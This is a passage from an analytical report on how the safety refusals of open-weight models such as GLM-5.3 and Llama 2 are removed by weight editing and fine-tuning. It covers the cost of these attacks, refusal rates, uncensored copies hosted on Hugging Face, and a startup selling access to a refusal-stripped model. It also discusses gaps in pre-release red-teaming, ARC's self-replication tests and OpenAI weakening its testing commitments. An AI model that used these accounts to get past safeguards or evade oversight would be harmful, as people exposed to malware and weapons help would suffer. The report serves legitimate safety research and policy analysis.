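August 31 is a more reliable date. That Monday, a startup launched a service running a version of GLM-5.3 without its usual refusals, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The startup therefore took at most three days after the weights were published to remove the refusals, unless it had received the weights earlier. Vonk (2026) also writes in *Open weights, no brakes*, a post on his personal blog, that modified versions were online within days.

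This was fast for a model with 753 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest Llama models in the earlier experiments. One possible reason is that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further without changing the architecture, so anyone who had already edited GLM-5.2 could probably reuse much of the procedure.

Few people can run the result on their own machines. The uncompressed model takes up 1,508 gigabytes, and the smallest compressed version that KIberblick lists still takes up 217 gigabytes and is noticeably worse. A desktop computer costing about €10,000 could barely load a mid-sized version. The site therefore argues that hardware is the real barrier and that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford such a machine could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. It adds that no provider can block people who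 run the model themselves.

### Anthropic's test

On September 29, a team at Anthropic published its own analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and found that attackers could get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests.

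The 100% figure comes from a version of GLM-5.3 whose weights Anthropic had edited. According to Vonk's summary of the analysis, the original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The edited version refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

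Arditi and colleagues spent less than $5 editing a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, which has about eleven times as many parameters, cost at least 880 times as much. Some of the difference is probably trial and error, since an experienced team would need only about a quarter of the computing. But even that team would spend $1,200, at least 240 times the earlier cost. GLM-5.3's refusals may have been harder to remove, or its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token, may have complicated the work. Anthropic may also have counted more of the preparation and testing than Arditi and colleagues did.

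The cost is still low for a company or an organized criminal group. The computing time is also consistent with the dates. On 32 GPUs, 600 GPU-hours take about 19 hours, so an experienced team could have finished an edit within a day of the release.

In the simulated tests, Anthropic had GLM-5.3 decide whether to attack a critical system. The model refused when asked outright. Anthropic then tried three ways of overcoming the refusal, running each variant 50 times. Two changed only the text the model received, and worked in 64% and 92% of attempts. The third edited the model's weights, after which it complied every time.

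The edited model complied fully in the simulation but still refused some of the direct requests. These results don't conflict, because the situation and the requests were different, and even 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%.

Fasano and colleagues also reported that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards in place. According to Vonk, however, Anthropic could try only one of the three methods on Claude through its API. The API doesn't permit another, and editing Claude would require its weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The result is therefore evidence that keeping the weights private protects refusals, but not that Claude's refusals would survive an edit. The GPT-4 experiments are a reason to doubt that they would.

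Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis doesn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay and ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. He thinks the company's concern may be both genuine and convenient.

The measurements are easier to trust than the phrase "without meaningful safeguards". Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the edit, and one uploader claims a similar refusal rate, 7.5%, for a modified GLM-5.3. The phrase is less reliable because a refusal rate above 90% is a meaningful safeguard when people use the model through a chat window, though it gives little protection against someone who has the weights and $1,200 to spend.

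### Counting modified copies

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for the AI news site Transformer. Ten months earlier, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an academic study, had reported a larger number, 8,608 repositories (the folders where Hugging Face stores models).

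Modified copies had not become rarer by July 2026; the count for that month used a narrower search. It covered only three kinds of label, while Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, including "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". The wider search finds more modified copies but also picks up models that may still refuse harmful requests. For example, a model trained to write dialogue for fictional characters might carry the label "roleplay" and keep most of its safety training.

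Labels are also unreliable because uploaders choose them. An uploader can call a model "uncensored" without showing that it refuses less, or leave the word out to avoid attention. A count of labels therefore includes some models that still refuse requests and misses some that no longer refuse.

Counting repositories also overstates the number of separate edits, because many contain the same model in a different form. More than half of those in Sokhansanj's study used GGUF, a file format designed for ordinary computers. Users often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, and each level of compression produces another version. On the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3, one group began offering compressed versions of the original model, ranging from 217 to 801 gigabytes. If five people repackage the same modified model and post it in separate repositories, a search will find six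 modified models, although only one edit was made.

Download figures might seem a better measure of use, but Sokhansanj gives several reasons for caution:

- Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of different people who download a model.
- It counts downloads for a whole repository, which may contain more than one model.
- It hides or doesn't track the figures for some repositories, including some of those in the study.
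- Running a model on a new computer or a fresh cloud machine can mean downloading it again.
- A company that has downloaded a model once can serve it to any number of customers without adding to the count.

The last two problems distort the download count in opposite directions. A researcher who starts a model on ten new cloud machines may add ten downloads, while a hosted service with a thousand customers may add one. The monthly total of more than 3 million downloads for gpt-oss-120b has the same problems, so it doesn't mean that 3 million people use the model.

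*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), an article by the technology chief of the AI safety company Alice, has the subtitle "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs". The text refers to millions of downloads, which could come from far fewer people. It also cites the popularity of an open-source tool that automates weight editing. By April 2026, users of the programming site GitHub had given the tool 17,800 stars, which work like bookmarks. The stars are good evidence of interest, but a person can star a tool without running it.

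The top 5% of uploaders in Sokhansanj's study accounted for more than 60% of downloads. Most of the thousands of repositories therefore contribute little to the total, and their number could rise with little change in use.

### How often modified copies comply

Researchers have to test a copy to establish that it has lost its refusals, because a label isn't enough. Sokhansanj gave the same unsafe requests, about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, to a selection of published copies and to unmodified models. Orr and his colleagues at Alice used the automated tool to make their own copies of models from six families, then compared each copy with its original on 110 requests about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism.

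The table lists their results alongside Anthropic's and the GLM-5.3 uploader's claim. The rates can't be compared exactly because the first two tests measured how often the models complied, and the last two measured how often they refused.

| Who reported the result | Models | Before modification | After modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Selected published copies | 18.8% complied | 74.1% complied on average |
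| Orr | Six copies made for the test | Consistently refused | 96–100% complied |
| Anthropic, according to Vonk | GLM-5.3, edited for the test | More than 90% refused | 2–12% refused |
| An uploader, according to Stokel-Walker | Published copy of GLM-5.3 | No figure | 7.5% refused |

Sokhansanj's study is the most relevant to what people download, because it tested several copies already in circulation. He calls the result a "complete safety inversion", but the copies still failed to comply with about a quarter of the requests on average. Some uploaders may have edited their models badly or mislabeled them. Model size made little difference, and some copies with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as copies with 70 billion. A person with modest hardware can therefore get a model that complies just as often, although it will usually have less knowledge and make more mistakes.

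The higher rates in Orr's test show what someone can achieve with a current tool and some care. He concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training doesn't affect how well the training resists weight editing. His main example is Nvidia's Nemotron, which went from refusing every request to fulfilling every one. The six models he tested are too few for such a general claim. In Young's larger comparison, the number of refusals that remained after editing varied widely with both the model and the method.

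Orr also warns that any teenager could now get detailed instructions for making drugs or bombs. His test measured whether the models would answer, not whether the instructions were correct. Alice sells services for detecting dangerous AI behaviour, so it benefits if potential customers take the problem seriously. This doesn't invalidate its compliance rates, and Anthropic's results with GLM-5.3 are similar.

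### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes. A model without refusals will help with an attack if asked, but it will also help a company test its own defences. The platform can't tell from the weights which use the uploader intended, so it has little evidence beyond the name and description.

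In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had other modified models on the site, including another GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, also a Chinese model. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the GLM-5.3 files, which made access slightly harder but didn't control what they did with the files afterwards.

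Hugging Face does not seem to apply its rule consistently, even to models openly described as tools for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 copy, still available in November, whose description said it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Its creators claimed that in their tests it had produced working keyloggers, which record what a victim types, as well as ransomware and password-guessing tools. Versions of DeepSeek-4.1 were also marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

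Taking down a modified copy doesn't stop anyone from editing the original weights again. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering such models to everyone.

The effect of a takedown depends on how hard it is to make another modified copy. For a model with about 30 billion parameters, the work can take minutes, so a replacement could appear the same day. Modifying GLM-5.3 would take hundreds of GPU-hours and considerable skill. Removing the few good modified copies of a very large model could leave many people without access to one, at least until someone else makes and uploads another.

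Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one of the automated removal tools, defended the practice to Stokel-Walker, saying that editing simply turns a model into an "answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report. He is not a neutral source, and neither labels nor download counts can confirm what people use the models for.

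Security workers need models that refuse less, and Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company in 2026 after leading US models refused to help. The company used the standard version, so this case supports having a capable open-weight model available for defence, but not necessarily removing its refusals.

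Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model once it has been released. Arditi, whose research made weight editing widely known, said he felt "a bit torn". He said he would like a middle way between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could study how to customize a model without removing all its safeguards.

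### Selling access to a modified model

Abliteration AI, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, launched its service on August 31. According to famesystems (2026), a German technology site, the company edited GLM-5.3 itself and doesn't offer the modified weights for download. It runs the model and sells access through an API, so customers can use a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals even if they lack the skill to edit the model and the hardware to run it.

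Three days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, customers could rent a modified version much as they would an ordinary hosted model. This weakens KIberblick's argument that the hardware keeps most people away from the model, although hardware was still a barrier for those who wanted to run it themselves.

The company advertises the service for offensive cyber work, red-teaming and testing AI agents. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company presumably left some refusals in place or added filters.

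Those limits don't appear to cover malware. Journalists who tried the service found it easy to get instructions for writing malware, according to Renascence's *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped*, which summarizes a report by the news site The Decoder. This second-hand account gives no success rate, but it suggests that describing a service as a tool for security professionals does little to restrict what other customers can do with it.

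The company also claims that its edit leaves the model's reasoning, coding and ability to act as an agent unchanged. Anthropic's edit caused no loss on science questions, which is consistent with this claim, but Anthropic edited its own copy and may have used a different procedure. In Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tests, a modified GLM run by a commercial service solved fewer tasks than the original, which casts some doubt on the claim.

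Critics objected more to the business of selling access to the model than to its quality. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in hosted models without their safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

A government could regulate a hosted service like this more easily than a downloaded copy, for example by ordering the company to filter requests or close accounts. When the service launched, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a framework in August 2026 under which the largest developers would voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release, but Gizmodo reports that the framework exempted all open-source models.

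## What pre-release tests examined and what they left out

Meta and OpenAI spent months testing the safety of Llama 2 and GPT-4 before releasing them in 2023, but researchers cheaply removed the models' refusals before the end of that year. The developers described their testing in papers and in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In almost all of it, testers tried to get harmful answers from the models through conversation.

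### How the developers tested

Meta had more than 350 people look for weaknesses in Llama 2. They were employees, contract workers and staff of outside firms, and some specialized in cybersecurity, election fraud, law or creative writing. The testing lasted several months, and Meta used the results for further safety training. (Gade and colleagues gave the same number for the people behind the imitation step of training, but Meta gave it for the testers.)

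The attacks Meta listed were all ways of wording a request, such as false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. Meta measured progress by how many successful attack prompts each tester wrote per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues later retrained the 13-billion-parameter version with at most an hour of computing, and it then fulfilled nearly every harmful request.

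OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually worked with more than 50. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes custom fine-tuning as "explicitly out of scope".

OpenAI gave the experts an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions but had minimal safety mitigations, and it answered questions that the released version refused. In tests on weapons proliferation, the experts found that it sometimes saved them several hours of research compared with using a search engine. OpenAI therefore had a fair idea of what GPT-4 could do without its refusals. It had not tested whether a customer could make the released version behave much like the early one again, which is roughly what Zhan and colleagues did that autumn.

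One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources. It found the versions it tried ineffective at these tasks. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote in the system card that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released the model before ARC had done either.

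OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, after some customers had used it in a private trial. The company announced that these customers' retrained models followed instructions better and worked with prompts up to 90% shorter, and that some had matched GPT-4 on narrow tasks in early tests. The safety paragraph of the announcement covers only the screening of training data. OpenAI had retrained models to examine before the launch, but it did not report how often they refused harmful requests.

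Safety testing in 2026 still centered on conversation, although the attacks had become more elaborate. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much harder to manipulate than its predecessor, based on attacks by its own staff, outside testers and automated systems. It also repeats attacks that worked in earlier testing periods. In a separate overview, OpenAI reports that Astra gives safer responses to difficult requests, some of them from real use.

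Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations with different safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested long conversations and tasks in which the model wrote code or operated a computer. At least one evaluation, on influence campaigns, used a "helpful-only" version trained to assist without the usual refusals. Testing this version shows what someone could do after removing the safety training, but not how hard it would be to remove.

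| Model or service | Who tested | Access and time | Treatment of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | More than 350 employees, contractors and outside staff | Conversations with successive versions, over several months | Not among the listed attacks |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 50 outside experts and OpenAI staff | Prompts, sometimes with added tools, from August 2022 to March 2023 | Out of scope |
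| GPT-4, 2023 | ARC | Early versions only, through prompts and a program that let the model act | No fine-tuning access |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning, 2023 | Customers in a private trial | The fine-tuning service itself | Results for usefulness; screening of data for safety |
| Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic | Conversations, coding and computer tasks | Helpful-only version in at least one evaluation |
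| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Manual and automated attacks, over several testing periods | Not part of the evidence for its robustness claim |

### What a perfect score can prove

Conversation tests can produce strong evidence about the model that takes them. In Qi and colleagues' obedience experiment, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled none of the 330 harmful requests, even with an instruction to obey. Suppose the model's true failure rate on requests of this kind is *p*. If the requests are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^330. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

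(1 − *p*)^330 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/330) ≈ 0.009

The true rate is therefore probably below about 0.9%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of requests, here 330, gives almost the same answer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to defend such tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. But a model that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass the 330-request test more than 99% of the time.

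The 0.9% limit also depends on the requests being independent, which they may not be. Qi and colleagues used 11 groups of 30 requests. If all the requests in a group always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 11 trials, and the upper limit would be about 24%. The correct limit is probably between the two.

After fine-tuning on the ten obedience conversations, the same model fulfilled up to 87.3% of the requests, nearly a hundred times the limit of 0.9%. The original test result was still correct for the original weights. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to produce harm, what they count as harmful, which threat they have in mind and how they choose their samples.

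More prompts would not have helped. To measure how much a clean result tells a tester, Kaur compares its probability under two hypotheses, one in which the model is dangerous and one in which its risk is acceptable. For *n* independent trials, the ratio is:

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Here *q*₁ is the chance that a single trial produces harm if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ is the chance if its risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

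This formula applies to retraining. Here, a "dangerous" model is one that loses its refusals after training on ten examples, and an "acceptable" model is one that keeps them. If the two refuse equally often in conversation, *q*₁ equals *q*₀ and the fraction is 1, whether the tester sends 330 prompts or a million.

A test that retrains the model can distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a retraining procedure produces harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt produces no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

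Early results give little reason to expect that models that refuse more often in conversation tests will also keep more of their refusals after retraining. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled fewer harmful requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it still lost most of its refusals afterwards.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer of an open-weight model evaluates one version, which other people then fine-tune, compress, merge with other models or connect to tools. Some of the resulting models would have failed the evaluation, but nothing requires anyone to test them before use. Toh and Jain add that the provider of a hosted model can detect and reverse a fine-tuning attack. The provider can certainly withdraw a retrained model it has noticed, but detection is less certain, since Qi and colleagues' training jobs apparently raised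 no alarm in 2023.

### Why the tests left out retraining

The simplest explanation for leaving out fine-tuning is that developers tested the product as customers would use it. This fits GPT-4 well, because when OpenAI released it in March 2023, customers could send it text but could not change its weights. OpenAI's analysis covered the whole hosted system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring, so leaving out fine-tuning was reasonable at the time. The explanation does not fit Llama 2, because Meta released the weights themselves, which users could fine-tune.

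Meta seems to have imagined a narrower kind of attacker. It acknowledged that some people would want to use Llama 2 for misinformation, or for information about bioterrorism and cybercrime, and it trained the chat models to avoid these subjects. That is a good defence against somebody who asks the model a question. All of the attack methods Meta listed work this way, and none involves changing the model first.

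Timing better explains why pre-release tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have left out fine-tuning. The model had been available for months before OpenAI let customers fine-tune it, so any tests before its original release examined a model whose weights customers could not change. New tests were needed once customers could fine-tune the model, but OpenAI's announcement of fine-tuning describes none for safety.

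OpenAI handled GPT-4 differently, and the new access route led to a new test. The company had said in August that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would follow in the autumn, and Zhan and colleagues did their red-teaming before the service became a regular product. Timing does not explain the case of Llama 2, whose weights were available from the first day.

A lack of time or access can explain gaps in the work of outside testers such as ARC, but not why a developer would not try removing the safety training from its own model. Both companies had the weights, the training software and staff who fine-tuned models for a living, and the retraining cost little.

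### The case that Meta accepted the risk

The remaining explanation is that the developers knew refusals could disappear and released the models anyway. The evidence is strongest for Meta, which published Llama 2 base models that had no safety training alongside the chat models.

Meta also tested both kinds of model for toxic language. The 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat model 0.01%. Meta warned people working with the base models to be particularly cautious and to use them only after significant safety training. It had chosen not to filter toxic text out of the original training data, arguing that keeping it made the models more useful for tasks like detecting hate speech, avoided accidentally removing text about some groups of people, and reduced the number of examples needed for safety training later.

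On this view, Llama 2's refusals were meant to protect ordinary users from harmful answers and to give businesses a chat model they could use without doing all the safety training themselves, not to stop a determined person. Conversation tests are right for that purpose. A retraining test would have shown Meta that people could remove the refusals from the chat model, but the base model already gave people much of what they would gain by doing so.

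Meta had reasons to think that publishing Llama 2's weights was worth the risk. It spared other organizations the expense of training a similar model, opened the technology to small businesses and let outside researchers study it. Losing its refusals also does limited damage if a model knows little that is dangerous. Meta acknowledged that Llama 2 lagged behind GPT-4, and it had tested whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons and called the findings marginal.

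Meta wrote that the weapons findings "were mitigated" but did not explain how. If the mitigation was safety training, it would have been removed along with the model's other refusals. Only a test on a model without refusals could show that the remaining risk was small, and Meta did not say which version its testers used for the weapons tests.

Meta wrote that it had tried to reduce any abilities the models might offer for misuse, which suggests that it expected safety training to do more than make the chat model polite. It prohibited unlawful uses in its licence and usage policy, but it had no technical means of enforcing these terms on other people's computers. Publishing the base models is good evidence that Meta accepted there would be Llama models without refusals, but weaker evidence that it knew a hundred examples would be enough to remove refusals from the chat models.

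OpenAI knew that fine-tuning could affect refusals, since it screened customers' training data for that reason. A few months earlier, it had described its safeguards for GPT-4 as limited and sometimes brittle. It seems to have misjudged how little data it takes to remove safety training and how harmless that data can look.

By 2025, developers explicitly recognized that people could remove a model's safety training after release. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for misuse as a test before publishing its weights, and Z.ai acknowledged during its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 that it would not control how people modified the model. Developers' ignorance of the risk may partly explain what happened in 2023, but it can't explain later releases.

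### OpenAI's commitment to test fine-tuned models

OpenAI had meanwhile promised to test retrained models. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to the strongest approach. In this approach, a company trains special versions of its model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, then measures what they can do. Adler praised the commitment but found limited evidence that OpenAI was keeping it.

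The commitment was mainly about dangerous abilities rather than refusals. In practice the two overlap, because testers can't measure how much a model knows about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. Training a version for the task therefore requires removing the refusals first.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had tested GPT-4o before and after adding safeguards, and had used custom fine-tuning to bring out the model's abilities. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI had run its fine-tuned misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on the newer o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for o3-mini.

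The Financial Times also reported that testers had only days to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some tests used checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the released model could behave differently. ARC had faced the same problem when it tested GPT-4 two years earlier.

OpenAI rejected the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated testing. OpenAI also said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no agreed standard required fine-tuning in tests, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly. The lack of an agreed standard is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI had set itself a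 standard and not applied it to its newest models.

Later that month OpenAI changed the framework. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that Adler objected because the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He welcomed the update overall. In a comment quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary. He would rather OpenAI drop the promise than keep it on paper and ignore it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had dropped it.

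OpenAI's spokesperson referred CyberScoop to a passage in the new framework. The passage covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the framework's capability thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Opening a fine-tuning service or publishing weights could count as an updated deployment under this wording. But the framework deals with severe harms, so it would not necessarily require a test for fraud or hate speech, which were among the categories in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

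OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Yet by June 2026, the company offered supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family. However, OpenAI tests customers' fine-tuned versions before deployment.

Outsiders partly filled the gap, again by testing the model through conversation. SplxAI, a company that sells AI red-teaming, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases in which GPT-4.1 played a financial adviser with 11 security rules. It found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. This result is useful to a business that wants to build such an adviser, but it does not show how fine-tuning would affect GPT-4.1.

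The argument about fine-tuning in safety tests predates the framework. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. The commenter said that everyone agreed but settled for weaker methods in the meantime, and that fine-tuning was still not normal practice nearly three years later.

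Another reader objected that no pre-release test can find the upper limit of a model's capabilities, because people later retrain the model and build better tools around it. Adler agreed in general, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and apparently don't test those either. The objection is much weaker for refusals, because developers can test today whether fine-tuning on a hundred examples removes a refusal, without predicting the best biology model that someone might build in two years.

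### How much access an audit needs

ARC's experience with GPT-4 raises the question of what an outside auditor should be allowed to do. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send prompts and read the answers. White-box access also includes the weights and internal activations, which lets the auditor run stronger attacks, look for the causes of a behaviour and fine-tune the model. The paper adds a third kind, access to information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model, which helps auditors decide where to look.

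If an auditor uses only prompts and fails to find a problem, the model may be safe, or the auditor may not have thought of the right prompt. Fine-tuning reduces this doubt because it searches for a change in the weights that produces the behaviour, which doesn't depend on the auditor's skill at writing prompts. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, so that readers can interpret the results. OpenAI disclosed what access ARC had, and without that disclosure ARC's finding would have looked much more reassuring than it was.

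The main objection to giving auditors a copy of the weights is that it creates one more place to steal them from, and a stolen copy, like a published one, cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues answer that developers can combine technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run tests on the developer's servers or in a secure room, under a contract with penalties.

Zhan and colleagues retrained GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to its weights. Their work suggests that auditors may not need the weights to test whether retraining removes a model's refusals. A provider can therefore allow such a test while keeping the model on its own machines. For an open-weight model, the security objection to sharing the weights with an auditor lasts only until the developer releases them to everyone.

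Cost is a stronger objection to some tests than to others. The Decoder notes that training a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous biological task takes specially prepared data, outside experts and a lot of computing. Checking whether refusals remain after fine-tuning is cheap by comparison, as the GPT-4 experiment showed, so a developer can afford to do it before every release even if it can't afford the biological training.

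Retraining can also make a test more dangerous. Fine-tuning a model to copy itself or acquire resources might produce the very ability the testers fear, and ARC considered it one of the riskier ways to test. But ARC saw more danger in underestimating what models could do than in an accident during a test. If the public will soon be able to retrain a model, the risk of an accident is a weak reason to skip the experiment, because other people will run it less carefully.

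After the GPT-3.5 experiments, Stanford HAI published a brief calling on developers to red-team the fine-tuning process and to tell customers that the original model's guardrails might not survive it. According to the brief, OpenAI had argued that models like GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if their providers took reasonable precautions. That argument is weaker if a customer can cheaply remove one of the main precautions.

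### What rules and company policies now require

When the Financial Times published its report in April 2025, developers had made only voluntary promises about safety testing to the US and British governments. The European Union has since gone furthest towards requiring tests that include retraining. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their risks, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how signatories can comply. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as manipulation by prompts, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Evaluators should also use fine-tuning, among other methods, to bring out a model's abilities, and should match what a realistic attacker could do.

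A developer that followed these provisions could not test an open-weight model the way Meta tested Llama 2. But the Code does not set a maximum harmfulness rate after retraining, so each company still has to decide how robust its model must be. Because tamper resistance is so low, a strict reading would be very hard for any open-weight developer to satisfy.

The safety provisions also apply only to models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Toh and Jain explain that the Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, took roughly 8 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. Under today's rules, Meta could probably release it again without a retraining test.

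Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger security and stricter controls on use. These policies can account for the removal of safety training if the developer measures ability on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as Anthropic does in at least one evaluation. They give less protection against everyday misuse of a model that falls below every threshold.

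According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An open-weight model could easily become such a system, since users can remove its safeguards within days of release.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators consider whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning when deciding who gets access to it. Regulators would sort models into three tiers by ability, autonomy, area of use and demonstrated safety. A model that fails the fine-tuning test would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move provisionally to a stricter tier. Small models for education could still have open weights, because the harm they can do is limited. For the most capable models, they would rule out public downloads even if the safeguards survive.

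## Tests that modify the model before release

A developer can also remove a model's refusals before release and measure what the model can do without them, on the assumption that other people will remove them later. The result doesn't depend on how well the refusals work. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before it published the weights in August 2025.

### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe a test that modifies a model before its release. Other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI team thought this approach was useful but incomplete.

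The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and the ability to collect specialist data, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the rate for Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, $1 million buys about 500,000 GPU-hours. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, about four times as many, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The earlier experiments on Llama models cost a few hundred dollars at most.

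OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a hard science exam. OpenAI then trained two specialized versions, one on biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

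OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous ability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### What the retrained models could do

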